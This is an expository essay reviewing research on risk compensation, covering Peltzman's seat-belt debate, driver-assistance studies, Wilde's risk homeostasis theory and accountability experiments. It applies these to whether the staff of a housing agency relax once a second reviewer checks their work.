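Bunn's curves describe how well guards perform, so they don't cover overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms at a generic group of facilities. Common-mode error made security fall as managers added guards. Shirking wasted guards and made the common-mode error worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it led to a critical state in which common-mode error could easily make it backfire.

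The equations in an earlier version of Ghaffarzadegan's paper explain this result. Managers start with two risky facilities and eight of the ten guards they need. They hire more guards whenever security seems too low, but they notice changes in security about six months late. When perceived security matches their target, the number of facilities grows by 15% a year. When it is 10% above the target, the growth rate is 40%, and when it is 15% below, building stops. Managers also use their facilities less intensively when they feel insecure. Security therefore stays close to the target while the numbers of guards and facilities both rise. In a four-year run that included disloyal guards, overcompensation even reduced the damage, because managers cut back once they noticed a problem.

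Over six years, the growing number of facilities requires more guards, but the organisation's capacity to supervise them stays fixed. Once the guard force exceeds that capacity by 20%, infiltration in the model is 20 times as likely per guard as it was at capacity. Security then falls, and starting with weaker adversaries only delays this. Ghaffarzadegan recommends expanding supervision along with the guard force.

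Ghaffarzadegan assumed these numbers because real data on security are scarce. The simulation can show that Sagan's mechanisms are coherent and how they might interact, but it cannot show that any plant behaves this way. The finding that overcompensation alone is harmless also depends on managers seeing security decline and responding in time. NASA, by contrast, knew about the trouble with the O-rings and kept flying, confident that the second ring would hold. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, considered the feeling of safety to be redundancy's most important effect. That feeling does little damage in the simulation because it soon adjusts to the actual level of security.

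The result is also not very reassuring because the simulation measures security as the strength of the guard force relative to what the facilities need. Like the housing agency's error rate, this ratio can look good even as total harm grows with the volume of activity.

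## Do drivers use up the safety they are given?

Sagan and Norman both used drivers as an example of people who offset a gain in safety by taking more risks. The claim about drivers is older than Sagan's argument. It is also easier to test, because the US government records every fatal road accident and nobody keeps a comparable record for guards or reviewers.

### Peltzman's model

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman reviewed the technical literature on how many lives such devices could save, and argued that it might overstate the benefit because drivers would change how they drove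 in response.

In Peltzman's model, drivers weigh what they gain from driving fast or aggressively against the expected harm from a crash. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the gain as extra time in which to earn money. If a device makes crashes less harmful, they take more risks. A worker in the effort model above reasons the same way when a better reviewer reduces the consequences of each mistake.

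The model also predicts more deaths among people outside the car. Suppose new equipment, such as seat belts, halves the chance that a crash kills the driver. If drivers then take more risks and have 20% more crashes, driver deaths fall by 40% instead of 50%, and pedestrian deaths rise by about 20% because the equipment doesn't protect pedestrians. If crashes double, driver deaths return to their original level and pedestrian deaths double. Researchers have therefore used deaths outside the car as a rough measure of how people drive.

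Peltzman related road deaths in earlier years to economic and other conditions, projected what the death rate would have been without regulation, and found that the actual rate was about the same. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". In Evans's notation, f was about −1, a virtually complete offset. According to Robertson, Peltzman found that extra deaths among people outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

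Peltzman later recalled the result a little differently, saying in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the regulations caused more accidents but milder ones, which left the number of driver deaths unchanged. In both versions he inferred how people drove from how many died, so *Regulation of Automobile Safety* makes a weaker claim about the cause, that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

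### Trouble with the projection

A small error in projecting deaths without regulation can greatly change the estimated offset. Suppose engineers expect regulation to cut deaths by 20%, and 50,000 people die with it in place. If the projection is also 50,000, the offset is complete. If it is 55,000, deaths have fallen by 9% and the offset is a little over half. If it is 62,500, there is no offset.

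Joksch and Peltzman (1976) argued over this weakness in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. He also thought that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important ones, and drawn conclusions about young drivers that did not match their accident records. Peltzman's second analysis, which compared places instead of years, conflicted with his first on important factors. Robertson rejected Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour as well as his statistics, citing other data that showed safety standards reducing deaths.

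Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, noted that many researchers shared Peltzman's view that the standards had failed to save lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering gain appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

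Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask a student who handed it in to redo it, but he still thinks it gave a provocative answer to a good question. He also says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. That is true of Crandall and Graham but hardly of Robertson.

### Seat-belt laws as a better test

New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had followed. Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) makes this comparison for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, controlling for lasting differences between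 states and nationwide changes from year to year.

Cohen and Einav also had to account for people being more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make seat belts look harmful. Before they adjusted for differences between states, a 10% rise in belt use was associated with about 1.1% more deaths inside cars and 1.6% more outside them. They think this problem probably explains why some studies seemed to confirm Peltzman, including later ones by Garbacz whose results pointed the opposite way from those in his own 1985 paper.

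To correct for this, they used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which let police fine only drivers they have stopped for something else, raised it by about 11 points. They estimated that a 10% rise in belt use cut deaths inside cars by about 1.3%. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly.

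A result that is not significant does not rule out a real effect. Each year about 35,000 people died inside cars and 5,000 outside them. At the upper end of the margin of error, extra deaths outside cars would have offset about a fifth of the lives saved inside them in one version of the analysis, and about two fifths in another. The data are therefore consistent with a modest offset, but not with the complete one that Peltzman reported.

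When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, one version of their analysis showed deaths outside the car rising by nearly 9% under primary laws, which did not fit their other results and which they could not explain. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary laws. With the longer record, that increase was no longer significant. Primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and most versions again showed no change in deaths outside them. However, when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, moving from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four versions.

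Belt laws have also saved fewer lives than crash research suggests. In laboratory studies, a belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of death in a crash by 40% to 50%. If a primary law raises belt use from 30% to 52%, and belts cut the risk by 45%, deaths should fall by about 11%. Cohen and Einav estimated that such laws reduced deaths by about 6%.

This gap could appear even if nobody drove differently, so it does not necessarily show an offset of nearly half. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, so those who start wearing belts are probably less likely to crash than those who still refuse, and the law would then do least for the drivers at highest risk.

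In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) compare crash-based estimates of the benefit of seat belts, which range from 40% to 60%, with estimates of about 10% from state-level studies. They argue that the higher figures are inflated because they are based only on crashes and don't account for driver behaviour. They are right that a study of crashes cannot show whether belts lead to more crashes. But the higher figures are for a person who wears a belt, while the lower ones are for whole populations in which only some people started wearing one, as Maheshri and Winston partly acknowledge. Much of the difference would therefore remain even if wearing a belt did not make people drive less carefully.

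### Measuring behaviour on the road

Death counts give only indirect evidence of how people drive. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes several studies that measured driving behaviour more directly.

In Sweden, Rumar and colleagues unobtrusively measured how fast cars with and without studded winter tyres took a curve. Drivers with studded tyres went faster but used up only part of the extra grip, so their cars were still less likely to skid.

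Evans and Herman measured a similar response. They had people sit in a stationary car where two private roads crossed, and recorded the last moment each person was willing to pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could set the person's car to accelerate strongly or weakly. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, so they used up 74% of the extra margin. The same people used both settings, so the difference can't be due to bolder drivers choosing faster cars. The study covered only one manoeuvre, though, and the drivers knew they were in an experiment.

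In other cases a safety measure seems to have increased the risk. Herms compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Vehicles hit 177 people on the painted crossings, killing 18, and 31 on the unpainted ones, killing three. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high there.

Evans suggests that painted crossings gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior did not justify. If so, a painted crossing resembles a human reviewer who is less effective than staff believe. But Herms counted collisions and did not measure how carefully people looked before stepping out. People who go out of their way to use a painted crossing may also be older or slower than those who cross anywhere, which could account for some of the difference in collisions.

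A safety measure can also increase crashes without making anyone careless. The green on Israeli traffic lights blinked for its last two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow was coming. Hakkert and Mahalel concluded that crashes increased. A later study filmed drivers and found that the blinking put them under more pressure as they decided what to do and gave them more chances to make a mistake. Some may have decided early to go through and then changed their minds, which would lead to rear-end collisions. The increase in crashes puts f below −1, but confusion could have caused the increase as easily as complacency.

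### Warnings and driver assistance

A collision warning is more like a later check than a seat belt is, because it helps correct a driver's mistake. In *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025) used data from car sensors to study whether such warnings change everyday driving. The data covered 195,743 vehicles, some with warning systems and some without, according to Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*.

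The effect on driving depended on the type of warning. Drivers with blind-spot detection, which signals that another vehicle is alongside, braked hard 6.8% less often and sped 9.3% less often than drivers with no such systems. Drivers with forward-collision and lane-departure warnings, which require an immediate reaction, braked hard 5.7% more often and sped 5.3% more often. Both differences grew over time. Yang and colleagues suggest that a less urgent signal gives people time to reflect and learn, while an urgent one triggers an automatic reaction and may lead to risk compensation.

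The speeding figures are better evidence of risk compensation than the hard-braking figures, because a driver who brakes sharply when a collision alarm sounds may be doing just what the designers intended. According to New Atlas' *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving*, the researchers counted a driver as speeding when the car went well above the average speed for that stretch of road. People who buy cars with these systems may differ from people who don't in ways that age, income and other recorded details miss.

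Even taken at face value, the offset was small. Yang and colleagues calculate that the extra speeding or hard braking reduced the urgent warnings' benefit in preventing collisions by about 1.7%. New Atlas reports that cars with those warnings still had 15% fewer collisions, and cars with blind-spot detection 19% fewer. Drivers with blind-spot detection instead became more careful, in ways the designers had not counted on.

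Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, matched police accident reports to every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018. They used the fact that carmakers introduced driver assistance at different times on different versions of the same model. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX got it in 2015, the middle version got it in 2018, and the cheapest did not get it during those years. Driver assistance, which included automatic emergency braking as well as warnings, reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14% and accidents involving several vehicles by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. For fatal accidents involving several vehicles, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether there was a benefit.

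These results already include the effects of any changes in how people drove, so for the types of accident that declined, riskier driving offset at most part of the systems' benefit. The results do not show how large the offset was, because calculating it would require a reliable estimate of how many accidents the systems would have prevented if everyone had driven as before.

A smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, measured a change in behaviour but not the net result. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that 40 drivers from the Boston area spent four weeks in cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the one in front. One of the two models could also help with steering. On limited-access highways, drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit with the systems on, according to Automotive Fleet,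 and by a common formula, their risk of a fatal crash was about 10% higher. The researchers left open whether the systems' faster reactions and automatic braking would make up for the extra speed. Some of the difference may also arise because drivers tend to switch on cruise control when the road is clear enough to go fast.

With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A four-week field trial, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation*, found that drivers paid less attention to the road with the system than when driving manually. The driver's job here is to catch the car's mistakes, so the trial shows people becoming less attentive when they check a system's work. It has little bearing on whether people take less care because a safety system will act after them.

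### When do drivers respond most?

Evans noticed that drivers respond most to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, grip or handling. They do not respond measurably to changes they cannot see, such as reinforcing beams inside a car's doors. They respond little to visible devices that matter only in a crash, and for compulsory seat belts he put f between −0.1 and 0.2. He thought that the likelihood of something unpleasant affects behaviour more than how unpleasant it is. A $20 fine does more to control speed than the added risk of death does, because death seems so remote on any one trip.

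This is a serious difficulty for Peltzman's model, which predicts that drivers will take more risks when crashes become less harmful, just as they would when crashes become less likely. Evans would expect drivers not to respond to most of the devices Peltzman studied.

Racing drivers seem to behave more as Peltzman predicted. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers responded more to changes that made accidents less deadly, a kind of change that ordinary drivers mostly disregard.

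The stakes may explain the contrast between racing and ordinary driving. A racing driver gains a lot by going slightly faster, and for much of the sport's history death was a real possibility in every race. Evans calculated that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had died at 1,400 times the ordinary rate per mile. He doubted that the same process could govern both racing and driving to work.

Evans's 24 comparisons are not a fair sample of safety measures, because researchers are more likely to study and report a surprising result. For ordinary drivers, the better estimates range from roughly no offset for seat belts to an offset of about three quarters for a car with stronger acceleration. Apart from Peltzman's unstable projection, the main cases of a complete offset or worse are Formula One, the painted crossings and perhaps the anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis, which the next section covers.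 Offsets are therefore usually partial, and their size depends on whether people notice the protection and what they can gain by using it up.

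## Do people hold their risk at a fixed level?

*Risk homeostasis* is the theory that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to a level they accept. It predicts a full offset, whereas most of the road studies above found partial ones. If the theory is right, a safety device cannot reduce accidents for long unless it also changes how much risk people are willing to take. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed the theory and applied it to driving, smoking and industrial work.

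### The control loop

*Safety Incentive Programmes* (Wilde, 2011) and a companion encyclopaedia entry on the theory compare people to thermostats. A driver compares the perceived risk of an accident with a *target level of risk*, the level the driver is willing to accept. If the perceived risk is above the target, the driver slows down or stays at home. If it is below the target, the driver goes faster or makes more trips. Everyone's choices together produce the year's accidents, which affect how dangerous driving seems, perhaps after a delay, and people then adjust again.

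Wilde thinks that roads, vehicles and driving skill cause fluctuations in accidents but no lasting change in the average, much as a slow heater makes the temperature of a house swing while the average stays close to the setting. But people who consistently underestimate a risk will have more accidents than they would knowingly accept, just as a house will be too warm if its thermostat always reads the temperature as too low.

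For Wilde, the target is the amount of risk at which people expect to gain the most overall from driving. It depends on the expected benefits and drawbacks of risky and cautious behaviour. A bonus for fast delivery raises a van driver's target, and a fine for speeding lowers it. Wilde doesn't claim that people enjoy danger.

Wilde illustrates the theory with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as an ordinary one. Smokers who hold back only for the sake of their health would smoke twice as many and die at the same rate. Fewer people would quit and more would start, so total deaths from smoking would rise. People would then cut down on other unhealthy habits until the overall death rate returned to its original level.

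Peltzman's model allows an offset of any size, and the effort model above gives a complete offset only with a particular curve. Wilde expects a complete offset from any measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk, so f in Evans's notation should settle at −1.

Wilde measures the offset per hour, not per kilometre. Suppose drivers average 40 km/h and have one accident every 10,000 hours, or every 400,000 km. A better road lets them average 60 km/h with the same risk per hour. They now have one accident every 600,000 km, so accidents per kilometre fall by a third while accidents per hour stay the same. A fall in accidents per kilometre therefore does not refute the theory.

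Wilde's examples include wider lanes in New South Wales, where cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of width. This shows that drivers responded, but not that the extra speed cancelled the whole safety benefit. In a Finnish study that came closer to testing this, researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly chosen road and compared it with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and accidents per kilometre did not appear to fall. If people drove faster and had as many accidents per kilometre, they had more accidents per hour, which is worse than a complete offset. If the theory is right, drivers should eventually have noticed and slowed down.

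### The Munich taxi experiment

The best-known test of the theory involved anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis. These brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car remains steerable and usually stops sooner. A German analysis of earlier crashes had predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested a competing prediction they derived from Wilde's theory. They expected the brakes to have no effect on accidents because drivers would become less careful.

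Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes and collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. German insurers had found higher crash rates in cars with these brakes, possibly because riskier drivers chose to buy them, and random assignment avoided that problem. Some types of crash were less common in the cars with anti-lock brakes and others were more common, with no clear difference in the total.

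In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also measured how people drove. According to Wilde's book *Target Risk* (1994), they fitted some taxis with hidden instruments that recorded acceleration, and very hard braking was more common in the cars with anti-lock brakes. Observers also rode as ordinary passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, and found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more near-conflicts with other traffic.

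This is good evidence of risk compensation, because the researchers measured behaviour directly and drivers were assigned to cars at random. It is weaker evidence that the compensation cancelled the brakes' whole benefit. Wilde gives a total of 747 accidents. If about half involved each group, chance alone could easily make the two totals differ by 10%, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Evans argues in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that the brakes did have such a benefit, because the extra crashes were less severe than those the brakes prevented, but Wilde reports that severity did not differ between the groups.

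Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated. One was paying less attention because they felt safer. Another was overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions, and Evans mentions snow and ice. Drivers who make that mistake are taking more risk than they realise, so they are not holding their risk at a level they have accepted.

The taxi company later made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. Wilde reports that accidents then fell sharply across the fleet, while the two groups still had similar accident rates. He sees this as support for his theory, since harsher penalties for risky driving should lower the level of risk that drivers aim for. But the penalties applied to the whole fleet at once, so there was no comparison group, and drivers now had a reason to hide small dents. Even if accidents did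 fall, any theory in which drivers respond to penalties would predict that.

### When Sweden and Iceland changed sides

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, and Iceland followed in 1968. Road deaths in both countries fell substantially after the switch, although many people had expected more accidents while drivers got used to it. Deaths then returned to their earlier trend, which took about 18 months in Sweden.

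In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless set out arguments for and against the theory, and the case in favour draws on this episode. At first, drivers overestimated how dangerous the roads had become, so they took more care than they needed to. As they learned that the roads were safer than they had feared, they relaxed and accidents returned to their usual level.

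Evans calls the initial fall a perverse effect, meaning that a change people expected to reduce safety increased it. He does not think explaining it requires assuming that drivers have a target level of risk. The Swedish authorities had also lowered speed limits and run a huge publicity campaign, which could have saved lives for a while whatever level of risk drivers wanted. An early study found that in the first two months fatal accidents were far below average but the total number of accidents was about normal, so people may have been driving more slowly without having fewer collisions.

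The later return to trend is weak evidence either way. Driving on the right is about as safe as driving on the left once drivers are used to it, so accidents would have returned to their usual level whether drivers were aiming for a fixed level of risk or had just stopped being unusually careful. A better test would be a change that makes roads permanently safer or more dangerous.

### The case against a fixed level

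Evans thought traffic records already provided that test. In the late 1980s, deaths per kilometre were more than nine times as high on some rural American roads as on urban interstate highways. Across the United States, they were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, but converting the figures still leaves a difference too large to fit the theory. If traffic on the interstates moves twice as fast, the rural roads still have over four times as many deaths per hour of driving.

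Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, replied that the seven cases in an earlier paper by Evans did not justify rejecting the theory. He argued that some of the data were consistent with it and that others were wrong. Differences between roads are a weak objection, since Wilde's claim is about people's average risk over time, not about every kilometre they drive. The long decline in deaths is a much stronger objection. Wilde answers that accidents per head of population have shown no downward trend, after allowing for periods of high unemployment. But accidents per head may have stayed the same because people spent more hours on safer roads. In that case the risk per hour fell, which the theory says should not happen unless people's target level of risk changes.

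In a 1998 rebuttal, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams accused Wilde of citing evidence selectively. Wilde had cited a study in which aggressive driving seemed to cancel the benefit of airbags, but left out many others that found fewer driver deaths in cars with airbags. Wilde also writes that seat-belt laws have not reduced road deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the comparisons of American states described above.

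The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala offered a rival explanation for why drivers speed up on better roads. They proposed that drivers aim for no perceived risk at all. On a bend, a driver chooses a speed far enough below the apparent limit to feel completely safe. A better road raises that limit, so the driver goes faster without accepting any more danger. Each safe trip around the bend makes a slightly higher speed feel safe too. In this theory, drivers want speed for its own sake or to save time, and their extra speed need not exactly cancel the safety gained from the better road.

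### Can anyone test the theory?

Evans's harshest criticism is that Wilde's supporters avoided refutation by changing their claim from a constant accident rate to a constant feeling of risk, which is much harder to check. The theory also loses most of its practical importance if drivers can feel the same level of risk while deaths fall by 90%. The traffic researcher Frank Haight wondered whether the theory was meaningless or just false.

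Adams comes to a similar view in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, though he is more sympathetic to the theory. He thinks people often underestimate risk compensation, but calls the theory "plausible but untestable" because nobody can measure target risk and no index captures all accident losses. So a fall in road deaths cannot refute the theory, because a supporter can always suggest that people took the risk somewhere else, that the target has fallen, or that drivers have not yet noticed how safe they are.

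Wilde also says that people's target level of risk rises when risky behaviour has less serious drawbacks. A device that makes crashes milder seems to reduce those drawbacks, yet he treats it as leaving the target unchanged. Unless he can say in advance which measures change the target, almost any result will fit his theory.

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to test the theory. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. report support for it from a driving simulator, where crashes cannot injure anyone. They say the theory would fail if costs and benefits did not affect how people respond to a change in danger. Melman repeated three well-known experiments for a doctoral thesis and again found that people drove much faster on wider roads. Earlier researchers had suggested that drivers adjust their speed to keep their experienced risk, effort or safety margin constant, but none of these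 measures convincingly explained the change in speed.

### Paying people to be safe

Wilde advises changing what people want. He recommends rewarding workers for having no accidents, which he thinks is better than rewarding particular precautions, since people who wear safety glasses to earn a bonus may become careless in other ways.

His examples are impressive. A German company promised its drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their earlier level within a year and stayed there for over three decades. California offered drivers an extra year on their licence for each year without an accident, and the accident rate fell by 22% in the first year. Drivers whose licences were due for renewal soonest improved the most. In two American mines, days lost to accidents fell to about 11% and 2% of their earlier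 levels.

Wilde acknowledges that workers sometimes hide accidents to protect a bonus, but says they hide only minor ones. He also notes that no well-controlled experiment has varied one feature of a bonus scheme at a time. If the gains are real, they show that incentives can make people more careful. That is not strong evidence for a fixed level of risk, because it doesn't show that people would have cancelled out the benefit of a better machine.

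### What would the theory predict for a team that gains a reviewer?

If nobody at the housing agency changes their behaviour, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors cuts wrong decisions from 40 a month to 16. Applying Wilde's theory means treating escaped errors as the accidents that staff are willing to risk. Staff would then notice that fewer mistakes were getting through and either take less care or work faster. If they worked the same hours, escaped errors would return to about 40 a month.

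The number of escaped errors per hour of upstream work, measured long after the reviewer starts, could refute this. The agency would need an independent audit of the letters it sends out to count these errors, because neither the staff nor the reviewer noticed them. It should also tell staff the true figure every month, so that a mistaken belief about the risk can't explain the result. Pay, deadlines and penalties should stay the same. The reviewer should correct mistakes without reporting who made them, because fear of embarrassment might otherwise lower the risk that staff accept. A similar team without a reviewer would show whether attitudes to mistakes were changing across the agency.

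If the upstream error rate rose from 4% to 6% under those conditions and escaped errors settled at 24 a month, the staff would have relaxed but the theory would be wrong. A return to 40 a month would fit the theory but not prove it, because the exponential effort model predicts the same number. The agency would also have to count errors at handover, in case the reviewer had stopped catching them.

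A reviewer who caught 90% of mistakes would be a harder test, because staff would have to change their behaviour far more before 40 mistakes a month got through again.

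## Should people whose work is reviewed behave like drivers?

People whose work is reviewed resemble drivers in some ways. A reviewer, like a seat belt, protects against the results of a mistake, so people may take less care to save time. But a reviewer can also tell them about their mistakes, and expecting this may make them more careful.

### Four conditions for risk compensation

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund reviewed the debate over risk compensation and proposed four conditions for predicting when it will happen. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, restates them as rules about when it will not. Road users are unlikely to compensate for a measure they do not easily notice, and they will not compensate if the measure does not affect them, if they have no motive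 to change, or if someone tightly controls their behaviour. Masliah (2018), in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, treats all four only as signs that people probably won't change their behaviour.

If a measure fails any of the four tests, people will probably compensate little or not at all. The rules don't predict whether or how much they will compensate if it passes all four.

Drivers easily notice better brakes and studded tyres because they feel the difference. The first-line reviewer at the housing agency would similarly notice the second reviewer if corrected files came back every day. The operator probably knows that the second reviewer exists but may see few of the corrections. A developer at an outside contractor may never have heard of the second reviewer. If so, any drop in the developer's care must have another cause.

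According to Vrolix, a measure can affect people by changing how they physically do a task, their attitude to it, or how risky it seems. A second reviewer mostly changes how risky a mistake seems. The first-line reviewer may worry less about each refusal, and the operator may feel freer to choose a score that leads the software to recommend more refusals. The developer may feel little difference, because a caseworker was already going to read every recommendation.

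Drivers can arrive sooner by speeding up, and people whose work is reviewed can also save time by taking less care. A first-line reviewer who skims 60 files goes home sooner. The operator could save an afternoon by loading applicants' records without checking them for gaps, and the developer could save weeks by dropping tests on unusual households. But someone who has to stay until five o'clock however fast they work has less to gain from rushing.

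**Freedom to change behavior.** Drivers have a lot of freedom to change how they drive, because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. The agency could limit the first-line reviewer's freedom by using software that keeps a file open until the reviewer has opened every attachment, though the reviewer could still leave the attachments unread. The operator's freedom is limited because a manager can inspect a record of the operator's settings. The developer has the most freedom, because few people at the agency could tell which tests were missing.

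The first-line reviewer is therefore the most like a driver. The developer has more freedom and possibly more to gain, but is the least likely to notice the second reviewer.

Vrolix also describes six factors proposed by the traffic researcher Elvik, two of which are useful here. One is whether people already take precautions against the risk. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road can speed up when engineers widen it. Similarly, a first-line reviewer who telephones applicants about odd figures has a precaution to give up, so the most careful staff may have the most room to relax.

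Like Evans, Elvik expects people to compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make them less harmful. It is unclear which kind a second reviewer is. For the applicant, the second reviewer prevents the accident, because the wrong letter never arrives, but for the first-line reviewer, the mistake has already happened and the second reviewer only makes it less serious.

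### What a reviewer does that a seat belt cannot

Unlike a seat belt, a second reviewer sees the first-line reviewer's mistakes and can report them to that person or to a manager. A closer comparison would be a delivery van that sent the driver's employer a message after every near miss.

The harm also falls on different people. A reckless driver may die in the crash, but when a worker wrongly refuses an application, the applicant is harmed and the worker suffers only guilt or blame. The economic concept of *moral hazard* fits this situation better than the driver's choice of speed does. According to Vrolix, moral hazard arises when one side of a deal can gain by making the other side bear some of its costs. For example, an insured driver may take less care because the insurer will pay for the damage and cannot see how the person drives. Similarly, a first-line reviewer who skims files shifts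 work onto the second reviewer and risk onto the applicants.

However, the second reviewer can see more than an insurer can. A wrong decision shows up in the file, and a missing calculation or an unopened attachment may too. The more the second reviewer can learn about how the work was done, the harder it is for the person being reviewed to relax unnoticed.

Drivers and reviewed workers also differ in what they learn from their mistakes. A driver who brakes too late usually finds out at once. If the second reviewer corrects files without telling anyone, the first-line reviewer may repeat the same mistake for years while believing their work is accurate. Errors would then stay high because of missing feedback rather than upstream relaxation. The next section covers an experiment on feedback in monitoring teams.

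### Does expecting review make people more careful?

People who expect someone to examine their work may want to avoid embarrassment, or may look for weaknesses before the reviewer can find them. Psychologists study this as *accountability*. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers define it in terms of who must answer to whom for what, under what rules and with what consequences.

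*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, reports many desirable effects of accountability on individual decisions and behaviour. The most common finding in such experiments is that accountable people take longer to decide. According to the review, laboratory results do not always carry over to public administration.

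To narrow that gap, one experiment tested professional regulators as well as students. Participants had to reach a judgment from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountable Governance, a research project, reports that accountability can improve regulators' decision time and recall of the information, and can prevent recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one read last.

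Accountability can reduce bias, but it can also make no difference or make bias worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when each happens. Tetlock and Mellers report that accountable people have made better-calibrated estimates, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right, and have paid more attention to evidence against their own theories. They also describe experiments in which accountable people became more defensive, stuck with failing investments, and were more easily misled by weak clues and plausible but faulty reasoning. Philip Tetlock, who did much of this research, told The Atlantic that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical.

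The details of those forms matter for the housing agency. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* lists three conditions, taken from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of this research, under which Tetlock found that people often engage in "preemptive self-criticism", looking for objections to their own reasoning before anyone else can raise them. People must learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable. They must not know what their audience thinks, and they must believe that it is well informed and wants an accurate answer.

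A first-line reviewer who hears about the second review only after deciding a case is more likely to defend the decision than to reconsider it. One who already knows the second reviewer's opinions tends to agree with them, because that is the easiest way to avoid criticism. Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters, whose job is to read the public mood. The agency's staff could learn a second reviewer's preferences from the decisions that reviewer sends back.

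Something similar happened in an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. *Do the Right Thing* reports that accountability could encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, and did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three equally skilled analysts who judge whether countries are developing nuclear weapons. The analyst who is most afraid of missing a weapons programme raises more false alarms. Suppose that 20 of the housing agency's 40 wrong decisions each month are approvals and 20 are refusals. If the second reviewer complains only about wrong approvals, the first-line reviewer can avoid complaints by refusing more borderline cases. Wrong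 approvals might then fall to 10 while wrong refusals rise to 35. Complaints would fall by half, but total mistakes would rise to 45.

Haidt, quoted by City Ethics, also notes that Tetlock's studies left out self-interest and strong emotions, and that people with something to gain from a particular answer may not think so openly. A first-line reviewer who wants to finish work sooner, for example, benefits from finding every file straightforward.

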